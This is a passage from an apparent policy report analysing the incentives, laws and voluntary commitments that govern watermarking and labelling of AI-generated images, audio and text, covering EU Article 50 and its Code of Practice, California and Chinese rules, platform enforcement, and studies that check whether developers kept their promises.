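Meta came closer to coordinating adoption on 2 December 2026. Sunnetci (2026) reports in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* that Instagram will stop recommending realistic AI content that its creator has not disclosed, and may restrict accounts that repeatedly break the rule. Creators can restore a post's reach by adding the label or winning an appeal, and Instagram promises that the label itself will not reduce reach. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that Facebook has the same rule, but doubts that Meta will enforce it well.

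Suppose recommendations bring a post half its audience and a label reduces its engagement by 7.5%. A creator who hides the use of AI loses that half if Instagram notices, so hiding is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below 15%. If the creator can recover half the loss by adding the label afterwards, the threshold rises to 30%. Instagram could therefore deter hiding without catching everyone who does it.

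Enforcement also has to catch content without machine-readable marks, which is the hard part. One of the ten tools in the September test, Luma, put only a visible logo on its files. Platforms labelled 2 of its 7 uploads, compared with 34 of 52 files with machine-readable marks. Creators who want to hide their use of AI can also crop out a logo. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects stricter enforcement to produce more false positives, since Instagram admits that its systems will make mistakes.

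Automatic labels can therefore put developers that mark their output at a disadvantage. Based on the September figures, a creator who does not disclose AI use is 37 percentage points more likely to get a label with a tool that marks its output than with Luma. If each label reduces engagement by 7.5%, the creator loses about 3% of engagement on average, which is probably too little to make many people change tools.

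A rule against AI content itself creates a much stronger incentive to leave output unmarked. *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Snapchat made fully AI-generated videos ineligible for recommendation in its Spotlight feed in August. If Snapchat finds such videos by their marks, creators are better off using a generator that doesn't mark its output. An observer should therefore ask whether a platform penalises AI content or only undisclosed AI content, because the first rule discourages developers from marking output and the second encourages it.

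| | Web encryption | Bulk email | AI images, audio and video | AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the coordinator see who has not adopted? | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Almost never |
| What does it withhold? | Search rank, a clean address bar | Delivery | Recommendations, on some platforms | Nothing yet |
| Who loses by staying out? | The site | The sender | The person who posts | Nobody |
| What does adopting cost? | Little, once certificates were free | Little | Little to add a mark, some engagement once labelled | Wary customers |

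Text has no coordinator of this kind. Instagram's and YouTube's disclosure rules cover realistic images, sound or video. LinkedIn would gain much from a tool that reads text marks, since a 2026 estimate suggests that over 40% of its long-form posts are AI-generated. The button it added in July for reporting "AI slop" relies on readers' impressions.

### Why OpenAI and others adopted Google's SynthID

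In May 2026 OpenAI began adding Google's SynthID watermark to its images, and at the end of July it extended this to audio, for which it had previously built its own watermark. OpenAI said that SynthID helps keep a signal in files that have lost their C2PA metadata. The September upload test supports this, because the signals that survived the platforms' processing were those that the two companies' own tools can read. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that a watermark can also contain a pointer to the file's Content Credentials, so a checker could recover metadata that a platform has stripped.

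The EU's Code of Practice was another reason. It calls for signatories to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, according to IPTC, and OpenAI announced its support for the Code on 11 June. OpenAI could meet the watermarking part with SynthID, which Google had used to mark over 20 billion items by the time it added SynthID checks to its Gemini app.

A shared method saves platforms a great deal of work. If eight platforms each had to connect to the detectors of ten developers, they would need 80 connections. With one common detector, 18 would be enough, ten for the developers who add the mark and eight for the platforms that read it. Cross-company checking already works to some extent. Rijsbosch and colleagues used Gemini to test for SynthID and found it in files from OpenAI and the video company Runway.

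Sharing a mark also weakens the first-mover penalty. A designer who dislikes SynthID in Gemini will find it in ChatGPT as well, so Google loses fewer customers by using it. None of the developers sharing the mark can claim that its version does less damage to the picture.

Sharing SynthID means that anyone who learns to remove it can remove it from every participating company's files, and that Google's partners depend on a competitor. In August 2026, Indicator found public detectors for only six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of the detectors. A shared mark also doesn't help identify output from tools that don't use it, as The Next Web pointed out when OpenAI joined.

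Each developer still uses its own key for text. One likely reason is that customers mind others checking their writing more than their pictures.

### What buyers can require

A buyer can make marking a condition of a contract, much as Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use encryption. Suppose the earlier developer with a $1 billion margin were offered a contract worth $20 million in margin that required marking everywhere. It could then lose 2.5% of its customers over marking, rather than 0.5%, before marking left it worse off. An expected fine of $20 million had the same effect.

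Examples of large buyers requiring AI output to be marked are hard to find. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden told the US budget office to write guidance on labelling the government's AI-made content, and told the council that writes federal purchasing rules to consider changing them to match. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the council had changed the rules. That month the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts recommended Content Credentials to organisations that publish media, but the advice did not bind suppliers. England's 2025 safety standards for AI products in schools covered filtering, monitoring and privacy but did not require marking.

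A contract can also secure marking for the buyer alone. OpenAI and Mistral let business customers switch marking on, so either company could satisfy a government department without marking output for its other customers. To coordinate adoption, the buyer would have to require marking by default across the supplier's products, and few buyers are important enough to insist on that. A school's contract also wouldn't cover essays that students write with personal accounts.

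Companies with duties under EU law create some demand for marks, and according to OpenAI's guidance for customers, they can pass on the marks in its output without further investment. But these companies want marks on their own content, so a supplier can serve each one separately.

App stores are better placed than most buyers to check for marks because they deal with the developer directly. Before approving an app, they could generate a few files with it and check them. A missing mark would then be as easy to spot as a missing certificate, though checking text would still require the developer's detector. Google Play already has a policy for apps that generate content with AI, which requires them to let users report offensive output but does not require marks.

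## Judging whether a regulator can coordinate adoption

A regulator can fine a developer that does not mark its output, while a platform or a large buyer can only withhold something the developer wants, such as reach or a contract. A regulator can also influence developers before any law exists, because companies sometimes adopt a voluntary standard to prevent a compulsory one.

### How the threat of a law produces voluntary standards

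In a 1998 paper on voluntary environmental agreements, the economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled a regulator that offers a firm a voluntary standard. If the firm refuses, the legislature may pass a law. The firm accepts any standard that costs it no more than the law's cost multiplied by the chance that it passes. For example, if a law that would cost the firm 50 has a 30% chance of passing, the firm will accept a standard that costs up to 15.

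The regulator makes a similar calculation. If the law would be worth 80 to the public and has a 30% chance of passing, its expected value is 24, so the regulator should accept any voluntary standard worth at least 24. If the firm is the stronger negotiator, it will offer little more than that. A weak threat can therefore still produce an agreement, but the agreement may be worth much less to the public than the law.

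*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, a 2000 paper by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, describes another source of pressure, the threat that the public will lobby for a law. Organising and lobbying take time and money, so firms can do just enough voluntarily that it is no longer worth the trouble. Using American data on toxic releases, the paper found that companies cut their releases more where the threat of regulation was greater, as measured by membership of conservation groups. On this theory, developers have little to fear from the teachers, readers and moderators who would benefit from output marking, because they are scattered and have no equivalent of those groups, though musicians and publishers are better organised.

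Heading off a law benefits the whole industry, so each developer would like its rivals to do the work. Suppose a law has a 30% chance of passing and would cost each of two developers 50, while marking voluntarily costs 12. If neither volunteers, each has an expected cost of 15. If both volunteer, the threat disappears and each pays 12. If only one volunteers and this halves the chance of the law, the volunteer's expected cost is 19.5 (12 plus 7.5) and the other's is 7.5. Each developer therefore does better by staying out, whatever the other does.

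Legislators can change this by making clear that they will drop the law only if both developers volunteer. A developer that stays out after its rival has volunteered then still faces an expected cost of 15, so it prefers to pay 12. But neither will want to go first, because a lone volunteer expects to pay 27.

The threat of a law also works only while companies can still prevent it. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 with a fixed date for its marking duty, and after that, voluntary marking could no longer prevent it. Anthropic and OpenAI waited until the duty took effect to mark text, but Google started earlier.

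### How large a sanction has to be

A law that requires marking changes a developer's decision only if breaking it is less profitable than complying. In the first example with two developers, each earned 8 a year more by not marking, whatever its rival did. The penalty for not marking must therefore average more than 8 a year. With a fine of 200, the yearly chance of paying it must be above 4%.

That chance is the product of several others. If the regulator examines a developer in one year out of five, finds the breach half the time and imposes a fine in half of those cases, the yearly chance is 5%, which is just enough. If the developer marks its output but quietly weakens the mark, the regulator might find the breach only one time in five, which lowers the chance of a fine to 2% and the expected cost to 4. But weakening the mark probably also gains the developer less than 8, because customers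 who dislike marks react to news about them rather than to detection rates.

A regulator can find breaches that outsiders cannot, because it can examine the developer instead of the content. Nobody can tell from an unmarked paragraph whether Claude wrote it, but an official with access to Anthropic's systems can generate a thousand paragraphs and run the detector on them.

### What Article 50 requires

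Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial. The method must work reliably, withstand alteration and be compatible with other companies' tools, but only to the extent that the technology allows. Cost and the state of the art both count in judging what a provider can be expected to do.

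The duty began on 2 August 2026, but less than a month earlier EU legislators had given systems already on the market until 2 December. They did this to let providers adapt without disrupting the market, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The extension rewarded companies that had put off the work and may lead them to expect another before the next deadline.

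The Commission's guidelines of 20 July settled several questions about the scope of the marking duty. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) reports that the duty covers summaries and substantial rewrites, but not spell-checking, light polishing or translation. Anthropic marks Claude's translations, so it does more than the law requires. Providers may also omit the mark when output stays within a closed business setting with proper safeguards.

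The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The Commission's AI Office alone enforces the duty when one company develops both the model and the system built on it, as with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Office also enforces it for systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most other systems, such as a start-up's app that runs on another company's model.

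The AI Office can demand access to a developer's systems, inspect its premises and bring in outside experts. It must publish its decisions, including any penalties. It can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a developer that ignores an order.

A developer with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion and a margin of €1 billion, 15% of which comes from the EU, could face a maximum fine of €60 million and daily payments of up to about €274,000. If marking in the EU drove away 1% of its customers there, it would lose €1.5 million of margin a year. Assuming that its other gains cover the running costs, a 2.5% yearly chance of the maximum fine would make marking worthwhile. If a typical fine were a tenth of the maximum, the chance would have to be 25%. Because the maximum depends on worldwide turnover while the lost customers are only European, even a modest risk of a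 large fine should persuade a big developer to comply.

Nobody can yet estimate that risk from experience, because by 5 December 2026 the duty had applied to new systems for only four months and to older ones for only three days.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The law lets providers choose their method. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in June 2026, describes one way to comply.

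| Type of output | Marks the Code requires | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Signed metadata and an invisible watermark | Anyone likely to see the content |
| Text inside a file, such as a PDF or Word document | The same two layers | Anyone likely to see the content |
| Free-form text longer than 200 tokens | A watermark only, since there is no file to hold metadata | Verified experts, if the provider restricts access |
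| Very short free-form text | None | – |

The 200-token threshold came out of discussions with the major providers. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said watermarks reduce quality only in very short texts. The exemption for shorter texts also covers those on which detectors work worst. But it means that most product reviews, comments and social media replies need not be marked, even though marks would help moderators there.

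Detectors must be free to use, although a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests. A provider can limit its text detector to verified users with a legitimate need, such as journalists, schools, researchers and regulators, but only until more reliable methods become standard. If a provider replaces its detector, the new one must still recognise content marked for the old one. If it closes its service without a replacement, it must hand the detector to the authorities. These last two rules prevent a signatory from making its old marks useless by abandoning its detector.

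By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. The Code offers four ways to do this:

- a standard connection through which one tool can send a query to many companies' detectors
- a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use
- a detector that a group of signatories runs jointly and that any other signatory may join
- another solution that works about as well

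If the detectors work together, a teacher or moderator will no longer have to try every company's tool. But the Code does not require a common watermark, and the quality of the marks limits how well a joint detector can work.

### Who signed, and why

The European Commission's Code (2026) had about 190 signatories by the end of July. By 18 November it had 266, of which 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for organisations that publish AI content, with some signing both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. About half of the July signatories were small and new companies. The list also includes a construction association, a central bank and several Greek news sites, so the total is a poor measure of how much AI output the Code covers.

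Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Moonshot and xAI were not on the November list. Their absence does not mean they refused, since a company can sign at any time or comply in another way. The clearest refusal concerned an earlier code for developers of general-purpose models. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta declined to sign it in July 2025, claiming that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", and that xAI signed only the safety chapter. Amazon signed that code in full.

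Meta's change of position is understandable, since it already had its own marks and its platforms can use everyone else's. The 2025 code also covered copyright and safety, where Meta may have had more to lose.

Signing the Code of Practice is attractive because the law binds a company whether or not it signs. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a provider that does not sign must show by other means that its marks comply. It may have to compare its methods with the Code's and may receive more requests for information. National authorities can also reach different conclusions about the same method. According to the Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the regulator will concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code.

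Suppose the Code's extra requirements cost a provider €1 million a year, and defending its own method instead would cost €600,000. Signing is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of a €60 million fine by at least 0.7 percentage points.

Law firms have described the Code's legal protection differently. WSGR told clients that following the Code creates a presumption of compliance. But according to the EU regulation of July 2026, such codes do not have this effect, and Faegre Drinker warns that signing is no safe harbour. A signatory can still be fined if its marks do not work. It can withdraw by letter, but it then loses the advantages of signing and still has the legal duty.

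### How California and China differ

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers providers of image, audio and video generators with more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden mark in the output, let users add a visible label and offer a free detector. The law does not cover text. In 2025 the legislature postponed the start from January to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's marking duty began, and extended the law to other companies. From 2027, large platforms must check files for standard provenance data and show it to users, and websites that offer AI models for download must not knowingly offer a system that lacks the required marks. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must let users add provenance data to what they record.

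The amendments address two weaknesses of voluntary marking. They require platforms to show marks, which many have ignored or destroyed, and they put some responsibility on sites that distribute open-weight models. A person can still remove the mark after downloading a model.

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. Services must put a visible label on AI-generated text, images, audio and video where it could mislead or confuse the public, and add a hidden label to file metadata. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. Platforms must check uploaded files for the metadata and tell viewers what they find. If there is no metadata, the platform labels the content as possibly AI-generated when the user declares it to be, and as suspected AI-generated when the platform finds other traces of AI. App stores must ask whether an app generates content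 and check its labelling before they approve it.

A user in China can ask a service for a file without the visible label. The service may agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but must then keep a record for at least six months. People with an honest reason for wanting such a copy can therefore get one, and the record can help trace misuse.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
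| Start | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for existing systems | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Hidden marks in images, audio and video | Required | Required from large providers | Required in metadata |
| Watermark in free-form text | Expected above 200 tokens under the Code | Not required | Encouraged |
| Visible label | Required from publishers, for deepfakes and some text | At the user's choice | Required in many cases |
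| Duty on platforms to look for marks | None in Article 50 | From 2027 | Yes |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | $5,000 a day | Under existing internet laws |

California's penalty is small for a large company. A year-long breach would cost about $1.8 million, or 0.18% of a $1 billion margin. In the two-developer example, the sanction is 0.18 and the gain from not marking is 8. The law can still work if companies care about their reputation or if marking costs them little, and marks in images and audio probably cost less than marks in text. But a developer that expected to lose many customers by marking could afford to pay the penalty instead.

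### Whether one region's law changes conduct elsewhere

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European rules through global companies the "Brussels effect". A company often applies a strict rule everywhere if serving each market differently would cost more than following the rule in all of them. Cars and chemicals are expensive to make in several versions. Software is easier to vary, but a developer must still work out where each user is and what happens when text crosses a border.

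Suppose a developer would spend $5 million a year to mark its outputs only in the EU, and it earns $850 million elsewhere. Marking everywhere is cheaper if the developer would lose less than about 0.6% of its customers outside the EU. A developer that marks when its competitors don't probably loses less than 1% of its customers, so many developers will be close to the point where either choice makes sense. This fits the different choices that Anthropic and OpenAI made.

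Each additional region that requires marks makes the split less worthwhile. If only $400 million of the margin came from places without a marking law, splitting would save the developer money only if it expected to lose more than 1.25% of its customers there.

For images, audio and video, the EU, California and China all require some kind of hidden mark, so a global company has little reason to keep an unmarked version. For free-form text, only the EU expects a watermark. Marks will therefore probably spread faster in images than in text, and watermarking text outside the EU is largely voluntary.

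The amended AI Act, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that sell in the EU wherever they have their headquarters. But Faegre Drinker reports that the Commission's guidelines exclude incidental or unforeseeable use in Europe, so an American company does not have to mark all its output in case some of it reaches Europe. This makes it legally safer to limit marking by region. The United Kingdom has no marking duty, so whether British users get marked output depends on each company's choice.

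### Whether compliance is only box-ticking

A company can follow the law and still tell the public almost nothing. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) calls this "Machine-Only Transparency". Ball, who writes software documentation, compares it to an automatic check that confirms every link on a page works but doesn't test whether readers understand the page. Someone who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark unless they think to check it.

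Duties other than marking partly address this objection. Article 50 also requires organisations that publish deepfakes, or unreviewed AI text on matters of public interest, to label them visibly. The Code requires image detectors to be open to the public, so a suspicious recipient can check an image.

The objection is stronger for the quality of the marks. The Code sets no minimum detection rate and no maximum false-positive rate. Until recognised tests exist, signatories use their own and need not involve independent experts. They give their documentation to the authorities on request, and it stays confidential. One developer's detector could find nine in ten marked passages and another's four in ten, and both developers could claim to comply. Carmakers met a similarly modest standard for automatic braking and then fought a stricter one.

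But the law refers to the state of the art, so the standard can rise without a new law. If Mistral can detect more than 90% of its marked passages at 256 tokens, a developer that manages 40% will find it hard to argue that nothing better is feasible. The developer could answer that Mistral's method reduces the variety of a model's answers more than its own does, and the AI Office would have to judge whether this is true. The Office's first published decisions will show how much of the Code it holds developers to.

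### Conflicting labels and small companies

Google signed the Code, but Massin, who heads the company's relations with EU institutions, argued that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse people, and that new rules could hurt competitiveness while the technology is still changing. The concern about overlap is reasonable for visible labels, since a video could carry a Chinese label, an EU icon and a platform's own notice. Hidden marks do not clutter the screen, but they can still conflict, as when a platform reads one metadata format and misses another. The Code's requirement that detectors work together should help, though it binds only signatories. Regulators could do more by accepting the same metadata format in each region.

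The duty is a heavier burden for a company with ten employees than for Google, because a detector takes about the same work to build at any size of company. The Code lets a small company rely on its model supplier's marks and detector, which helps only if the supplier has them. Small companies also face lower maximum fines, so one with €5 million in turnover could be fined at most €150,000 instead of €15 million.

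Lighter rules for small companies can also make it profitable for them to leave text unmarked. Suppose a small company has €2 million in turnover and earns €200,000 a year from customers who choose it because its text is unmarked. Its maximum fine would be €60,000, so it could pay the fine every year and still make money. To stop this, the authorities would need to order the company to change or withdraw the product. California exempts generators with a million monthly users or fewer.

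### When rivals may agree on a feature

Developers could avoid much of this by agreeing among themselves to mark their output. But competition law limits such agreements, because companies that settle a product feature together stop competing on it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

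In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, partly by agreeing that none of them would install a device before a set date. The carmakers settled without admitting to a conspiracy. A pact among AI developers to start marking outputs on the same day could likewise become an agreement not to start earlier.

Good intentions are not a complete defence under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. EU law allows some agreements that restrict competition, but only if the affected customers get a fair share of the benefit. Marking may have trouble meeting this condition, because most of its benefit goes to people who are not the developers' customers. The developers could reply that many people who write with chatbots also read other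 people's AI text, so they would benefit too.

An agreement is easier to defend if any company can join, the technical terms are public, participation is voluntary and each company remains free to do more. Companies should not exchange product plans or forecasts of lost customers. A joint promise not to sell unmarked text is riskier because it removes a choice that some customers want. A penalty that rivals impose on each other, such as the one that solved the prisoner's dilemma in the earlier example, is also riskier.

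A regulator can remove most of this risk by setting the rule and imposing the penalty itself. Under the EU's Code, each company makes its commitments to the Commission, not to its rivals, and the underlying duty binds all of them. Developers in the United States that want to coordinate on marking text lack that protection, so some may be staying out of a pact because of genuine legal advice. But competition law does not stop a developer from marking its own output, publishing the method and letting rivals use it, as Google did with SynthID-Text.

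## Checking whether developers did what they promised

To check a promise, an outsider needs to know which products it covers, when it applies and what result would break it. The carmakers' braking pledge specified a share of vehicles, a production year and a test. Promises about marking usually omit at least one of these details, as the table shows. The figures in the table's last column are invented.

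| Promise | What it leaves open | A version that outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023: develop "robust mechanisms" to mark audio and visual content | How robust, and by when | By a named date, 95% of new images still test as marked after a screenshot |
| OpenAI, October 2026: mark text from ChatGPT and Codex for eligible users in the EU | Which users and which text are eligible | From 2 December, 90% of 400-token prose passages from any EU account test as marked |
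| Anthropic, 2026: mark all text from a published list of Claude models | How often a detector should find the mark | The same 90%, for each model on the list |

Another gap in the White House wording is that it covers only systems a company introduces after developing its watermark, so a company that never finishes a watermark never breaks that part of the promise.

### Scoring the White House commitments

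In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by seven AI companies. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text of the commitments.

The research team used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside tests. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

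The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Each indicator is worth 3.3 points, and the two scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company, so the one-indicator gap between OpenAI and Anthropic means little.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
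|---|---|---|
| Mark audio and visual content | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can and cannot do | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Test models for dangerous behaviour before release | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 3 | 17% or 23% |

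The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish something, so extra time explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that fitted the commitments. They also found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for everyone else. This is nearly the same finding, because all six members were July signatories. The only other July signatory, the start-up Inflection, scored 37%. The pattern may show only that large AI companies publish more.

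The score for marking is high partly because the researchers gave 100% to the half of the companies that make no image or audio models. The other eight averaged about 84%. Six of them scored 100%, Stability AI met three of the four indicators, and Apple met none. The commitment also did not mention text, so OpenAI scored 100% even though it was holding back a working text watermark at the time.

Protecting model weights has the lowest score of any commitment, whether Palantir is given zero, as in the paper's text, or 100%, as in its table of results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and ten or eleven companies met none, depending on which figure is used for Palantir.

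### Why a silent company scores badly

Weight security also shows the method's main weakness. A company may have good defences against theft but keep them secret because describing them could help an attacker. Wang and colleagues would give that company zero for weight security. They acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything.

Suppose two companies each make 30 promises. One keeps 28 and publishes evidence for 14 of those, while the other keeps 18 and publishes evidence for 16. If they are scored on published evidence, the first gets 47% and the second 53%, although the second broke ten more promises. A missing point therefore means only that a company has not shown that it kept a promise, which is not enough to conclude that it broke it.

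The method can also be too generous. The researchers gave a company credit for one constructive step even if its other actions had the opposite effect. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because of its partnership with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. But the researchers didn't accept a company's own assessment of itself. Salesforce cited its rewards programme for people who report security flaws, but got no point because it did not say that the programme covered its AI systems.

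Anthropic publishes a page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each one, and Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same. Such a page makes checking faster, but the company still chooses the evidence. Outsiders can sometimes check output marking by testing the product themselves instead of relying on the company's account.

### Testing the images themselves

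In early 2025, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig looked for marks in the output of 50 image generators. They took the systems from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and from the most popular models and apps on Hugging Face. They asked each system for a neutral picture ("A PhD student") and a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused the deepfake of Trump, they asked for one of a flood in Maastricht instead.

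They then read the metadata of every image and ran each image through C2PA's checker and the two public detectors for invisible watermarks. They also searched each system's documentation and code for mentions of marking. Of the 50 systems, 19 marked at least some of their images. The results differed widely by type of provider.

| Type of system | Number tested | Marked consistently | Marked some images | Share with any mark |
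|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own model in its own app, such as ChatGPT | 10 | 8 | 0 | 80% |
| An app that uses another company's model through an API | 15 | 3 | 3 | 40% |
| Models and apps on Hugging Face | 10 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| An app under its own brand that does not name its model | 15 | 2 | 1 | 20% |

Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large providers have their own reasons to mark images, such as keeping generated images out of their training data or off their social platforms. They found that marks often disappear when another company builds on a model. For example, Stability AI's own app marked its images, but the researchers found no mark on images from its Stable Diffusion XL model on Hugging Face. Stability AI had signed the White House commitments, but it is unclear whether a page on another company's site counts as one of its "publicly available systems".

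Their table also allows a rough test of whether signing made a difference. Four of the ten companies that ran their own models had signed (Adobe, Google, OpenAI and Stability AI), and all four marked their images. Four of the six that had not signed also marked theirs, including Midjourney and xAI. The numbers are too small to show an effect, but they suggest that the companies that marked without signing had other reasons to do so.

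Testing products gives companies credit for watermarks they don't disclose. Six systems had an undisclosed invisible watermark, and a score based on disclosure would have given them zero. The watermark came from an open-source library used with Stability AI's and Black Forest Labs' models, so some of these providers may not have known that their images carried it.

The survey would have missed any private watermark that a company never mentioned. It also checked only two images per system. If a system marked half of its images at random, both images would lack a mark a quarter of the time and both would carry one a quarter of the time, so the survey would have misclassified the system half the time. Nobody was breaking the EU law then, because the marking duty had not started. The survey is most useful as a baseline for comparison with a repeat under the new law.

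### Scores that researchers repeat

Checking whether a developer keeps a promise after attention fades requires more than one survey. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, comes closer to such a check because it has scored developers three times on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. The average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025.

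Much of the large fall after 2024 comes from a change in the companies included. The researchers left out some companies that had scored well and added four, including xAI and Midjourney, that scored between 14 and 32. Only nine companies appear in both editions.

| Company | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
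| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Average of these nine | 55 | 49 |

These nine companies' scores fell by 6 points on average, compared with 17 for the headline figure. Part of the 6 points may come from harder questions, because the researchers had also changed some of the indicators. But seven of the nine companies fell, and the drops at Meta and Mistral are too large for harder questions alone to explain. The earlier rise may also partly reflect a change in method. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to send in their own reports, which brought out information the companies had never published.

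The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers safety practice more broadly, including developers' frontier safety frameworks. Outside experts grade each company from A to F. Between December 2024 and December 2025, Anthropic rose from C to C+, OpenAI from D+ to C+, Google DeepMind from D+ to C and Meta from F to D. No company scored above C+ in any edition in that period. The grades depend on judgement, and the Institute changed the questions between editions, so a half-grade change could mean very little.

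Neither index covers marking in much detail, and a developer could weaken a text mark a great deal without changing its overall grade. The best example to follow for a record of marking is still the annual table for automatic braking, which has one row for each company and uses the same measurement every year.

### Public detectors for images, audio and files

Such a table needs detectors that people outside the company can use. Antipov (2026) explains in *Детектор сказал «не ИИ». Почему верить ему нельзя*, a guide to the available tools, that image generators now draw hands and imitate photographs so well that inspecting an image by eye can only raise suspicion.

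Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports a test of these tools in August 2026, soon after the EU and California rules took effect. Indicator and WITNESS, a human-rights group that specialises in video, chose 13 companies with enough users to fall under the California law, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney, xAI's Grok, the voice generator ElevenLabs and the music generator Suno. They left out Anthropic because Claude doesn't make photorealistic images or video.

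Only six of the 13 companies seemed to have a dedicated public detector, and just one of those detectors recognised every image made by its own company's generator. Indicator describes the missing detectors as apparent breaches of the law. The charge is stronger under California's rules, which already applied in full, than under the EU's, which gave existing systems until December. Some of the other seven companies may have released a detector since.

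The detectors also have a narrow scope. OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT Images* says that the company's public tool, OpenAI Verify, looks for OpenAI's own marks, can miss them if they have degraded, and gives no verdict when it finds nothing. Anthropic's checker reads the Content Credentials that Claude attaches to files such as PNG and JPEG images. According to Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*, any tool that supports C2PA can read them too. An outsider can therefore test whether Claude attaches them, without Anthropic's help, by asking Claude for a hundred image files and counting those with a valid credential.

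### Text marks in December 2026

Nobody can run the same test on Claude's text without Anthropic's permission. By early December, three large developers were marking text or had announced that they would, but none had made a text detector available to the public.

| Developer | Text it marks by default | Who can check text | What anyone can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Most text from Gemini, since 2024 | Testers whom Google has selected | Files with a SynthID watermark, through Gemini |
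| Anthropic | Text from all listed models, worldwide | Approved organisations and some business customers | Files with Claude's Content Credentials |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU | Approved researchers and expert organisations | OpenAI's images and audio |

Mistral also marks text by default in most versions of its assistant.

Anthropic's promise is the easier one to test because the company specifies exactly what it covers. In early December, Anthropic's help page listed 19 models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The page warns that six of the older ones may not carry the mark reliably if a customer changes the settings that control how the model picks words, so a fair test has to leave those settings unchanged. Claude text that customers get through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services should also carry the mark. The page doesn't state how often the detector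 should find it.

OpenAI, by contrast, published detection rates, which testers can compare their results with, but according to Rijo it did not explain in its documents what makes text from ChatGPT or Codex eligible, or name the API models that support the mark. If a tester in Paris finds no mark in a ChatGPT answer, OpenAI can reply that the text was not eligible. On 6 November, a month after the announcement, Timewell (2026), a company blog that follows the subject, could not confirm that the mark had reached individual users.

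An approved researcher could find out in an afternoon whether OpenAI marks text for EU users. The researcher would generate ten 400-token prose passages from an ordinary EU account and run the detector on them. If the text is marked and OpenAI's 95% detection rate is right, at least seven passages will almost certainly test positive. If the text is unmarked and the false-positive rate is 1%, the chance of two or more positives is below 0.5%.

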